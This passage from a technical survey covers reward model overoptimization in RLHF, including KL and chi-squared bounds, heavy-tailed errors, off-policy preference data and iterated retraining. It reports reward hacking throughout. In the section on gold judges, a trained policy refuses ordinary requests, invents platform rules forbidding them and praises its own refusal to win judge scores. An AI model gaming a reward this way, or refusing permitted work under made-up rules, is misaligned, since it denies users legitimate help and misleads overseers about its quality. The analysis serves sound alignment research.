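The team warned that these results could be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so KL grows more slowly even without an explicit penalty. The team could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the penalty did.

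In a recent sweep, KL penalties again did little for gold reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning first. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the gold scores. With penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the policies all showed similar reward hacking, with high scores from the training judge and falling gold scores. The sweep is weaker evidence about KL as a measure, because the paper reports the weights but not the KLs the policies reached.

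Other experiments found that a KL penalty helped. In Çağatan and Akgün's summarization runs, policies with a well-chosen penalty stayed stable at learning rates that led to overoptimization without one. The penalized 6.9-billion-parameter policy also stayed at a low KL. This is compatible with the penalty acting like early stopping, since a policy that stays at a low KL doesn't reach the point where overoptimization begins. *iADD* (2026) reports that a KL penalty reduced reward exploitation in image generation, though the penalized version performed worse than the paper's own method, which had no KL penalty.

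A KL penalty can also preserve bad behaviour that the reference policy already has. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, training without a penalty made answers that exploit this flaw rarer. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The policy with the lower KL performed worse because it kept more of the reference policy's mixture of correct answers and exploits.

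### When the gold judge is wrong

Nearly all of these experiments measure error against another model, so they miss any mistake that the proxy and the gold judge share. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup left out the difference between the gold labels and what people want. They also warned that their curves might stop holding once policies could manipulate a reward model.

Liu and colleagues found such a case when they trained policies with judges that reasoned before scoring. The gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply, with no sign of overoptimization. When the researchers read one policy's responses, they found that it refused ordinary requests, invented usage rules that forbade them, and added a note praising the refusal. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it replied that the platform did not allow essays.

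The trick worked on both the training judge and the gold judge, so the measured reward model error stayed small while the real error was very large. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not help. On a public creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

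## Why can two policies at the same KL differ greatly in reward model error?

KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so a policy can make a few responses many thousands of times more likely without raising its KL much. If the reward model badly overrates those responses, the mean error is large even at a KL of 1 nat. Another policy can reach the same KL by modestly changing the probabilities of common responses, and its error may stay close to zero.

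### Two policies at about 1 nat

Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's responses contains an exploit that the reward model overrates by 10 points, and the reward model scores everything else correctly. Policy A uses the exploit in 10% of its responses and otherwise matches the reference policy. The table compares Policy A with best-of-7 sampling against the same reward model.

| | Policy A | Best-of-7 |
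|---|---|---|
| Share of responses with the exploit | 10% | 0.0007% |
| Largest density ratio | 100,000 | 7 |
| KL (nats) | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 10,000 | 2.8 |
| Mean error (points) | 1.0 | 0.00007 |

Best-of-7 picks the exploit whenever one of its seven samples contains it, but that happens only seven times in a million. Best-of-7's mean error is about 14,000 times smaller than policy A's, even though its KL is slightly higher.

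Policy A makes the exploit 100,000 times more likely, but the natural logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5. The exploit makes up 10% of policy A's responses, so it adds 1.15 nats to the KL. The other 90% are slightly less likely than under the reference policy, which subtracts 0.09 nats. If the exploit were ten times rarer under the reference policy, policy A's KL would rise by only 0.23 nats, but its chi-squared divergence would rise tenfold, to 100,000, because it depends on the average of the density ratio itself. For best-of-n, Mroueh gives the chi-squared divergence as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 2.8 for n = 7.

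Policy A is close to the worst case for its KL, because no policy at 1.09 nats can use this exploit in more than 10.3% of its responses. A policy with the same chi-squared divergence as best-of-7 could use it in at most 0.17% of its responses, which would give a mean error of 0.017 points.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some error distributions, reward model error has no upper limit at a given KL. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number a, the probability of a value above t exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough. They show that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any number M and any positive number ε, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL below ε.

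We can construct such a policy by raising the share of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t, while keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. These responses add at least t × c/t = c points to the average score. The KL is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's share of responses above t. For an exponential tail, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t, so the KL levels off at a fixed value as t rises. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero.

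The table works this out for c = 10 and two possible tails.

| Threshold t | Policy's share above t | KL if p = 1/t³ | Chi-squared if p = 1/t³ | KL if p = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 1,000,000 | 9.99 |

Every policy in the table gains about 10 points of proxy reward or more. A 10-point gain takes about 0.020 nats of KL with the heavy tail and nearly 10 nats with the exponential tail.

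The construction also works for whole responses. It reweights responses only by their score, so responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. By the chain rule, the KL over responses then equals the KL over scores. A language model can represent such a policy exactly, because any distribution over responses can be written as a product of next-token probabilities.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy whose KL approaches zero must have nearly the same mean true reward as the reference policy, so almost all of its extra proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their proof does not assume that error and true reward are independent. In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same result, they call that assumption the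 weakest part of their earlier work and say they can guarantee nothing when the true reward is also heavy-tailed.

Limiting the chi-squared divergence rules out the policies in the table only if the errors have a finite mean square. If p fell like 1/t^1.5, the mean square would be infinite, and the chi-squared divergence would also shrink to zero as the threshold rose. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related guarantee for the Rényi divergences, which include KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. At any order above 1, limiting the divergence also limits the mean proxy reward, provided the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, up to scale. That condition allows many heavy tails but excludes power laws such as 1/t³.

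### Light-tailed, independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no maximum, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward of the optimal policy without limit.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies each reference probability by exp(proxy reward/β), which equals exp(true reward/β) · exp(error/β). When true reward and error are independent, the error factor has the same average effect at every level of true reward. The true rewards then have the same distribution as they would with a perfect reward model at the same β.

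Reward model error can be large even when true reward improves. If true reward and the error are both normally distributed with equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is error, and a given improvement in true reward takes twice the KL that it would with a perfect reward model. In this case, the error slows the improvement but never reverses it.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with several error distributions. At each n, the policies had the same KL whatever the distribution. The true reward had a standard deviation of 2, most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1, and the reward and error were drawn independently. With normal errors, the selected true reward kept rising up to n = 65,536, or about 10 nats. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose at first but usually began to fall at an n of about 100 or 1,000. With errors from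 the Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, it never rose much above zero. So at 10 nats, the true reward could still be rising or could already have fallen from its peak, depending only on the error distribution.

### When the size of the error depends on quality

The independence assumption probably fails in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model that gives confident prose higher scores may overrate confident wrong answers more than confident right ones.

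The paper gives an example that shows how little dependence between error and true reward it takes to break the positive result. The true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. For all others it is zero. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from responses in the middle band rather than from better ones, because only responses in that band can be greatly overrated. Stronger selection on the proxy therefore does not keep raising the average true reward. The paper gives the limit of that average as 0, but selection also favours the top of the band, so it should approach 1.

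Kwa and colleagues think the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured comes from some dependence between the reward model's error and the true reward. Their reasoning is that reward models seem to have light-tailed scores, and light-tailed errors that were independent of the true reward would not make it fall. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models they tested.

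A participant in the discussion below *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* concluded that without independence between error and quality, "we can predict effectively nothing". This goes too far for reward model error itself, since the limits on its mean at a given KL depend only on the distribution of errors under the reference policy. But those limits do not determine whether the true reward rises or falls, which also depends on how error and quality are related.

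### Tests on real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a real reference policy writes text, not random tokens. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, since a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel against a heavy-tailed true reward.

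Sampling also tends to miss very rare responses. A set of 16,000 texts has a 1.6% chance of including an exploit that appears once in a million texts. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. Other researchers had developed the method to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training.

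The best string it found scored only about 2.6 points above the average Llama text, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. Suppose a policy writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama. Its KL is 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,340) = 13.35 nats, and its average score rises by 0.026 points. This policy is the opposite of policy A because it has a very high KL and almost no gain in proxy reward. Selecting the best-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's own texts would also give a KL of 13.35 nats, but if scores are normally distributed, it would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations.

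This is fairly good evidence that nonsense strings are a poor way to raise reward at a low KL, but weaker evidence about exploits that come in many versions, such as flattery. A policy can flatter the user in many ways, and its KL depends on their combined probability under the reference policy, which is far higher than the probability of any single string. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

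### Would training find such a policy?

A policy that exactly maximizes the penalized proxy reward does use rare exploits. The table compares this optimal policy at three penalty strengths with best-of-n at about the same KL. It uses the earlier example of the one-in-a-million exploit, and assumes that the exploit's true reward is average and that all other scores are correct and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

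| β | KL (nats) | Share using the exploit | Mean error | Mean error of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.3% | 0.13 | 0.00004 (n = 4) |
| 0.8 | 1.86 | 11% | 1.1 | 0.00016 (n = 16) |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 98.5% | 9.8 | About 9 (n = 2 million) |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 takes the exploit from appearing in almost no outputs to appearing in almost all of them. Best-of-n can select the exploit only if it appears among the n samples from the reference policy, which is unlikely until n is large. At low KL, best-of-n's reward model error is therefore thousands of times smaller.

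Reinforcement learning in practice has a similar protection, because it learns only from responses the policy samples. In two million samples, roughly the number in the original RLHF experiments, a one-in-a-million exploit would appear about twice. The most extreme responses in the heavy-tail construction, which the reference policy writes once in a trillion attempts, would probably never appear. However, training can reach an extreme response gradually if each small step towards it earns more reward.

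Kwa and colleagues created such a case by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error to a reward model, based on how often a response used "the". They trained a 1-billion-parameter model using PPO and adjusted the penalty to keep KL near a target of 0.5. The policy first wrote normal text with slightly more uses of "the", and later wrote responses crowded with it, while the proxy reward rose above one billion. The experiment shows that training can gradually find an exploit despite a KL penalty, but not that the policy found one at a low KL, because the paper does not report the final KL and text crowded with "the" would be extremely unlikely under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues also note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

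They think ordinary penalized training is unlikely to produce vanishing KL, because the low-KL policies are only one family among many with high proxy reward. They expect proxy reward and KL to grow together more often, possibly raising the true reward as well. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value. In their simplified account, a policy can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it uses an exploit, and how extreme the exploit is. Better quality and more frequent exploits both use up KL. Once the exploit earns most of the proxy reward, giving up quality loses little of it and leaves more KL for the exploit. They think the true reward would then probably fall back to about the reference policy's level. They did not separately test this argument about incentives.

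### Responses missing from the comparisons

A KL-regularized policy can also go wrong when all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails. Huang and colleagues show this with four responses and n comparisons, all sampled from the reference policy. The table uses n = 1,000.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
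| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

The reward model can learn only the true rewards or a version that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. The probability that no comparison contains either rare response is at least 6%, and about 13.5% when n is large. In that case, both versions fit the data equally well, so the reward model may learn the wrong one without any increase in its measured loss.

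Optimizing this learned reward with a KL penalty of β = 1/(2 log n), or 0.072, produces a policy that gives the familiar response and the bad one about half the time each. Its KL is 3.4 nats, its mean error is 0.5, and its true reward is about 0.25, no better than the reference policy's. With a weaker penalty, the policy mostly gives the bad response. Always giving the familiar response would have earned a true reward of 0.5, and the comparisons contained plenty of evidence about that response.

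A stronger penalty avoids the bad response but also limits how much the policy can improve where the reward model is right, so no single β solves both problems. Huang and colleagues show this by adding a second prompt, on which the reference policy gives the best response half the time and the reward model scores everything correctly. The best response is only slightly better than the rest. A penalty strong enough to avoid the bad response on the first prompt keeps the policy from giving the best response on the second more than about two-thirds of the time. The resulting loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the loss at 1,000 comparisons requires a million.

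Their alternative, χ²-Preference Optimization, trains directly on preference pairs and adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. For rewards between 0 and R, this lowers the cap on the optimal policy's density ratio from exp(R/β) to 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap drops from about 22,000 to 11. In the four-response example with β = 1/√n, or 0.032, the resulting policy gives the bad response 0.8% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.496.

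Training with a χ² penalty guarantees, with high probability, a policy almost as good as any policy that the comparisons cover well. The shortfall relative to such a policy is at most proportional to √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² is that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference and n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The proof relies on the transfer bound, in which the error grows with √(1 + χ²). The penalty grows with χ², so it outweighs the extra error once χ² is large enough. A KL penalty cannot do this, because χ² can be very large while KL is small.

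The guarantee does not extend to finding the rare good response, since no method could identify it from comparisons that never include it. It also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policies considered include the optimal one, and that developers choose β well, although the best value depends on quantities they do not know. The bound contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when true rewards span five points, so it is more useful for understanding how the shortfall shrinks with more data than for predicting the shortfall of a particular training run.

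*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that the chi-squared divergence suits this problem only because researchers judge the reward model by its average squared error. The paper proposes a divergence that counts only the part of a policy's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's. With M = 100, that excess is almost 10% for policy A and zero for best-of-7.

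### Changes the reward model ignores

KL can also rise without any increase in error, as Gao and colleagues noted. Suppose the reference policy uses British spelling in 1% of its responses, and training happens to make the policy always use it. This adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL. If spelling affects neither the reward model's scores nor the human judgments it imitates, and is unrelated to everything that does affect them, the reward model error does not change.

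Adding this habit to best-of-7 raises its KL from 1.09 to 5.7 nats and leaves its mean error at 0.00007 points. It then has more than five times policy A's KL but a tiny fraction of its error. The chi-squared divergence also rises, from 2.8 to about 376, because it depends only on the two policies' probabilities, not on the reward model's scores.

### Sorting the causes

The policies below differ in the size of their density ratios, what they changed, and how the reward model scores the responses they now favour. The second and third policies resemble policy A, except that 10% of their responses do something else that is equally rare under the reference policy.

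| Policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, favouring an overrated response | 1.06 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Favouring a correctly scored response | 1.06 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Favouring a response underrated by 10 points | 1.06 | 10,000 | −1.0 |
| Best-of-7 | 1.09 | 2.8 | 0.00007 |
| Best-of-7 with British spelling | 5.7 | 376 | 0.00007 |

Policy A and best-of-7 have similar KLs but very different density ratios. A large ratio makes a large error possible because it can make a mistake common that was too rare to affect the reward model's average loss. Developers can detect large ratios by checking the log ratios of individual responses as well as the average. Under policy A, one response in ten would have a log ratio of 11.5.

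Two policies can have equally large density ratios relative to the reference policy and still differ in whether the change affects anything the reward model scores. A change in spelling adds KL but no reward model error, while a change that optimizes for the proxy reward tends to add both.

The first three policies in the table have identical KL and chi-squared values and differ only in their reward model errors. In practice the three are not equally likely, because optimization selects for high scores and so finds overrated responses more often than underrated ones.

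Changing the reward model can remove its bias toward overrating unfamiliar responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to avoid this bias. With the original reward model, policies trained with KL regularization performed much better than policies trained without it, but with the pessimistic one, the unregularized policies did better. Moving away from the reference policy is much less dangerous when the reward model underrates unfamiliar responses.

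## Is the reference policy a good stand-in for the reward model's training data?

The reference policy is a good stand-in if it generated the responses that labelers compared and the prompts have stayed the same. But the comparisons often include responses from other models, and the prompts often change. KL from the reference policy can then understate or overstate the policy's distance from the reward model's training data, depending on which way the policy moves.

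### Distance from the data

Write D(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x in the reward model training distribution. For any response, log(π/D) equals log(π/π_ref) plus log(π_ref/D). Averaging over the policy's responses gives

KL(π‖D) = KL(π‖π_ref) + E_x E_{y∼π(·|x)} [log π_ref(y|x) − log D(y|x)]

Training software reports only KL(π‖π_ref). The last term is an average over the policy's own responses, so it changes as the policy changes, and it can be positive or negative. It is zero for every policy only if D and the reference policy are identical. Developers usually cannot calculate it because they would need to know the probability of each new response under D.

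Suppose the reference policy writes half its responses in style X and half in style Y, while 99.9% of the reward model's training data is in style X. Within each style, the wording follows the same distribution in both the policy's responses and the training data.

| Policy | KL from the reference (nats) | Last term | KL from the data (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
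| Always style X | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.001 |
| Always style Y | 0.69 | 6.2 | 6.9 |

The policy that always uses style X is closer to the data than the reference policy is. The policy that always uses style Y writes only a kind of response that makes up 0.1% of the data. The KL penalty would be the same for both policies.

If the reference policy wrote a share c of the responses to each prompt in the data, D(y|x) is at least c·π_ref(y|x), so the last term is at most log(1/c). With a share of 10%, KL from the reference understates the distance from the data by at most 2.3 nats. It can overstate that distance by far more. For example, a policy that learns to write like one of the other models in the data may end up far from the reference but very close to the data.

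### Where the comparisons come from

Reward models usually learn from responses by an earlier policy or a mixture of policies, as Kenton Tang and colleagues note. Many developers use public datasets because collecting new comparisons during training is expensive. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists several, including WebGPT's 20,000 human comparisons of answers, UltraFeedback, which was built with GPT-4, and a set of about a million AI-generated preferences over outputs from several models. These datasets weren't designed around the reference policies of the developers who download them.

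Researchers call preference data on-policy if the responses come from the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts responses from a recent checkpoint, and describes mixing on-policy data with existing off-policy datasets. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training assistants, uses such a mix. Its developers made 19,444 on-policy and 96,911 off-policy comparisons from prompts already used in supervised fine-tuning, then added comparisons from other prompt sources. About 17% of the comparisons on the reused prompts were therefore on-policy. If the starting policy wrote both responses in each on-policy comparison, and the mix was the same for every prompt, the last term in the identity is at most 1.8 nats. If it wrote only one of the two, the limit is 2.5 nats.

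*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) gives direct evidence of a gap before any optimization. It compared responses sampled from starting policies with the dataset's responses to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The starting policies gave their own samples the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. The figure would be about 50% if both sets of responses came from the same distribution. This test does not measure the gap in nats, and differences in length could explain part of the result, since longer responses usually have lower probabilities.

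Developers can also move the reference policy closer to the data. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that when other models wrote the responses, it can help to first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses. KL from this new reference should better indicate distance from the data, although the rejected responses may still be unlike anything the model writes.

### When the prompts change

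KL from the reference compares two policies on the same prompts, so it does not measure how far those prompts have shifted from the reward model's training data. Suppose the reference policy wrote all the responses that labelers compared, but only 1% of the prompts were programming questions. If half the prompts in reinforcement learning are programming questions, KL from the reference is still zero before the first update, but the pairs of prompts and responses are already 1.6 nats from the training data, entirely because of the prompts.

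Kenton Tang and colleagues separate this prompt shift from the change in the policy. They show that the multiplier √(1 + χ²) in the chi-squared limit on reward model error is at most a prompt factor times a policy factor. With ρ for the distribution of prompts during optimization and ρ_label for the distribution in the comparisons, the prompt factor is

√(E_{x∼ρ_label}[(ρ(x)/ρ_label(x))²])

For the programming example, the factor is √(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99), or about 5. The limit on reward model error is about five times looser than with matching prompts, even though the policy has not changed. If a kind of prompt never occurs in the comparisons, the factor is infinite and the limit gives no information.

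The policy factor is √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence between the policy and the reference on the prompt where it is largest, so one extreme prompt can dominate the factor. Kenton Tang and colleagues define the reference policy as whatever policy or mixture generated the compared responses. If the training software uses a different model as its reference, their policy factor does not describe the KL that developers log. Separating the prompt and policy factors still helps developers decide what to label next, because comparisons on new prompts reduce the prompt factor and comparisons of the current policy's responses reduce the policy factor.

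### Does a mismatch at the start matter?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models that differed in their training data and in the language model they were built on. It used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO on prompts from the Tulu preference data. It also used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from the starting policy. The table leaves out three reward models that scored poorly on the benchmark.

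| Built on | Trained on | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu data, with or without Skywork data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Skywork data only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu data, with or without Skywork data | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The starting policy scored 54.1 on the tasks used to evaluate PPO. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tasks, so they can be compared only with each other.

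Reward models trained only on Skywork data, a separate collection of preferences, had high benchmark accuracy but produced worse policies than those trained on Tulu data. They also did worse than eight of the nine matched reward models at best-of-16 selection among the reference policy's responses. Best-of-16 is only about 1.8 nats from the reference policy, so the disadvantage was present even at a small KL divergence. The Skywork data differ from the Tulu data in prompts, responses and labels, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

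The reward models built on Llama did even worse in PPO, although they were the best at choosing among 16 responses. One of them was trained on the Tulu data alone, like most of the matched reward models, and its policy reached only 56.4. D was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. Even an exact measurement of KL(π‖D) would therefore leave out something that affects how a reward model behaves as the policy moves. One possible cause is a bias that Malik and colleagues found when they scored eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did.

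Experiments with direct alignment methods, which use no separate reward model, give mixed results. In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model improved in 10 of 14 settings when it learned from its own responses. When it learned from responses by aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative. The researchers attribute this to the source of the responses, not their quality. But aya-3B is also a much smaller model, so quality could still be part of the reason.

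*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy and off-policy data performed almost equally well, and that a balanced mixture of the two performed best. *AIR* (2025) also found that mixing helped: pairing one of the policy's own responses with a response from another model led to scores 2.56 points higher than purely on-policy pairs and 1.38 points higher than purely off-policy pairs. Purely on-policy pairs did worst, even though they match the reference policy most closely.

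This makes sense if training moves the policy towards better responses that the reference rarely produces. Comparisons that include such responses, for example from a stronger model, cover some of what the policy is likely to produce. The last term in the identity above is negative for a policy that moves this way. These experiments measured only the quality of the final policy, so they are indirect evidence about reward model error.

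### Estimating the distance with a classifier

Researchers can estimate the distance from the data using samples from D, without knowing D itself. They train a classifier to distinguish the reward model's data from the policy's outputs. If they train it on equal numbers of both, an ideal classifier's log odds that an example came from the policy equal log(π/D) for that example. Averaging these log odds over the policy's outputs gives an estimate of KL(π‖D).

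Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used this method on simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained classifiers on the robots' situations and actions from 50 runs in the reward model's data and 50 runs by the trained policy, then added the estimated KLs in both directions. In one task, a robot arm had to feed a person. When the reward model's input included what happened to the food, the robot succeeded 97% of the time and the estimate was 4.7. Without that information, the success rate fell to 4% and the estimate rose to 45.7. The robot still brought the spoon to the person's mouth, but it spilled the food on the way.

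High estimates of this kind are probably imprecise. When a classifier can separate the two sets of examples perfectly, it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident, so the estimated KL depends partly on when training stops. Responses from a heavily optimized language model would often be this easy to separate from older data.

Tien and colleagues also subtracted the estimated KL from the learned reward to try to keep the policy near the reward model's data. They tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 10, and none helped. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy found behaviour that the classifier mislabelled as familiar. They had trained the classifier beforehand and did not update it, so, like the reward model, it became less reliable as the policy moved away from its training examples. The result is weak evidence about classifiers that keep training on the policy's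 latest outputs.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

A reward model with limited capacity cannot be accurate everywhere, so training makes it most accurate on the responses that are common in its data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the best fit for the reference policy's responses is then generally not the best fit for a later policy's responses, even with unlimited comparisons. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The correct weight for a comparison of y₁ and y₂ is

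w = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) / (π_ref(y₁|x) · π_ref(y₂|x))

Weighting the loss this way gives an unbiased estimate of the reward model's average loss on the current policy's responses, without new labels. But these weights vary enormously, as do the importance weights used in KL estimation. If each response in a pair is 50 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, the pair's weight is e^(−100), and a few other comparisons may dominate training.

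Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights. In their language model experiments, they replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% reference policy and 10% current policy, then raised the ratio to the power 0.001. This caps every weight at 1.0023 and gives the pair with a correct weight of e^(−100) a weight of about 0.90, so they retrained the reward model with almost the same weighting as the original.

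The full method still did clearly better than ordinary PPO. It retrains the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, then measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the policy's summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset. The win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was 62.9% with PPO and 73.6% with three stages of the full method, averaged over three runs. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate was 80.5% with PPO and 89.6% with the full method. On a chatbot task, the Qwen model's win rate was 66.1% with PPO and 69.5% with the full method.

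They also tested parts of the method separately, with one run each on the summarization task.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with KL measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained over three stages. The remaining difference is not much larger than the variation between runs, so the evidence that reweighting itself helps is fairly weak. The researchers move the reference because they expect the retrained reward model to be more accurate near the latest policy, but this cannot explain a gain with the original reward model. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also improved PPO, though not to the level of the full method.

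Moving the reference at the start of each stage also resets the logged KL to zero, but all the reward model's comparisons still come from the original policy. A low KL in the third stage therefore doesn't indicate that the policy is close to the reward model's data.

As Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, their method requires the probability of every compared response under the policy that wrote it. Developers need such probabilities to calculate the last term of the identity too. If they know which open models wrote the data, and in what proportions, they can compute D(y|x) as a weighted average of those models' probabilities. They can't do this for responses written by people or closed models. Some datasets also keep only the best and worst of several samples, which changes D.

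### Collecting new comparisons

Developers can also have labelers compare the latest policy's responses and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model chose the better answer to each, and the researchers trained a new reward model. In the main experiments, they then restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model and optimized it with PPO and a very weak KL penalty.

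Each round restarts from the same model, so KL from the reference is comparable across rounds, while D changes. Beyond about 200 nats, first-round policies had negative gold scores, but fourth-round policies still had positive scores at the same KL. This is good evidence that how many nats a policy can safely move from the reference depends on where the comparisons came from.

The amount of data does not explain the whole improvement. The fourth-round policies also avoided the collapse when Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on only the newest comparisons, or on an equally large sample from all rounds. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. A policy's KL divergence from a pool of four equal parts exceeds its divergence from the closest part by at most log 4, or 1.4 nats, by the same argument that limits the last term of the identity. Pooling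 therefore keeps the early comparisons, which cover the start of each run, and the pool is at most slightly further from the policy than the newest comparisons alone.

If each round instead starts from the latest policy and measures KL from it, the newest comparisons also come from the reference policy. KL then roughly measures distance from the reward model's most recent data, as it is often assumed to do. But starting from the latest policy made training less reliable. A policy that had overoptimized in one round often failed to recover in the next, partly because its responses had lost much of their variety. Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice, even though the logged KL is then a worse measure of distance from the new data.

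Retraining did not remove overoptimization in either case. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and gold reward remained. Tien and colleagues had less success with repeated retraining in their robot experiments. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons involving ten new runs of the policy. The reward model still predicted preferences well, but the policy performed badly.

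## Do other measures track reward model error better?

Several measures have outperformed KL in particular experiments. Most of these experiments used the measure as a training penalty and compared the resulting policies with those trained under a KL penalty. Such comparisons show which penalty works better, but not which measure better tracks reward model error. A direct test would take policies at the same KL and check whether the other measure identifies the ones where the reward model's error is larger. Few studies have run a test close to this.

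### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence reacts more strongly than KL to rare responses that a policy has made much more common. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect it to true reward. They assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r across the reference policy's responses. If we measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations, then

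gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

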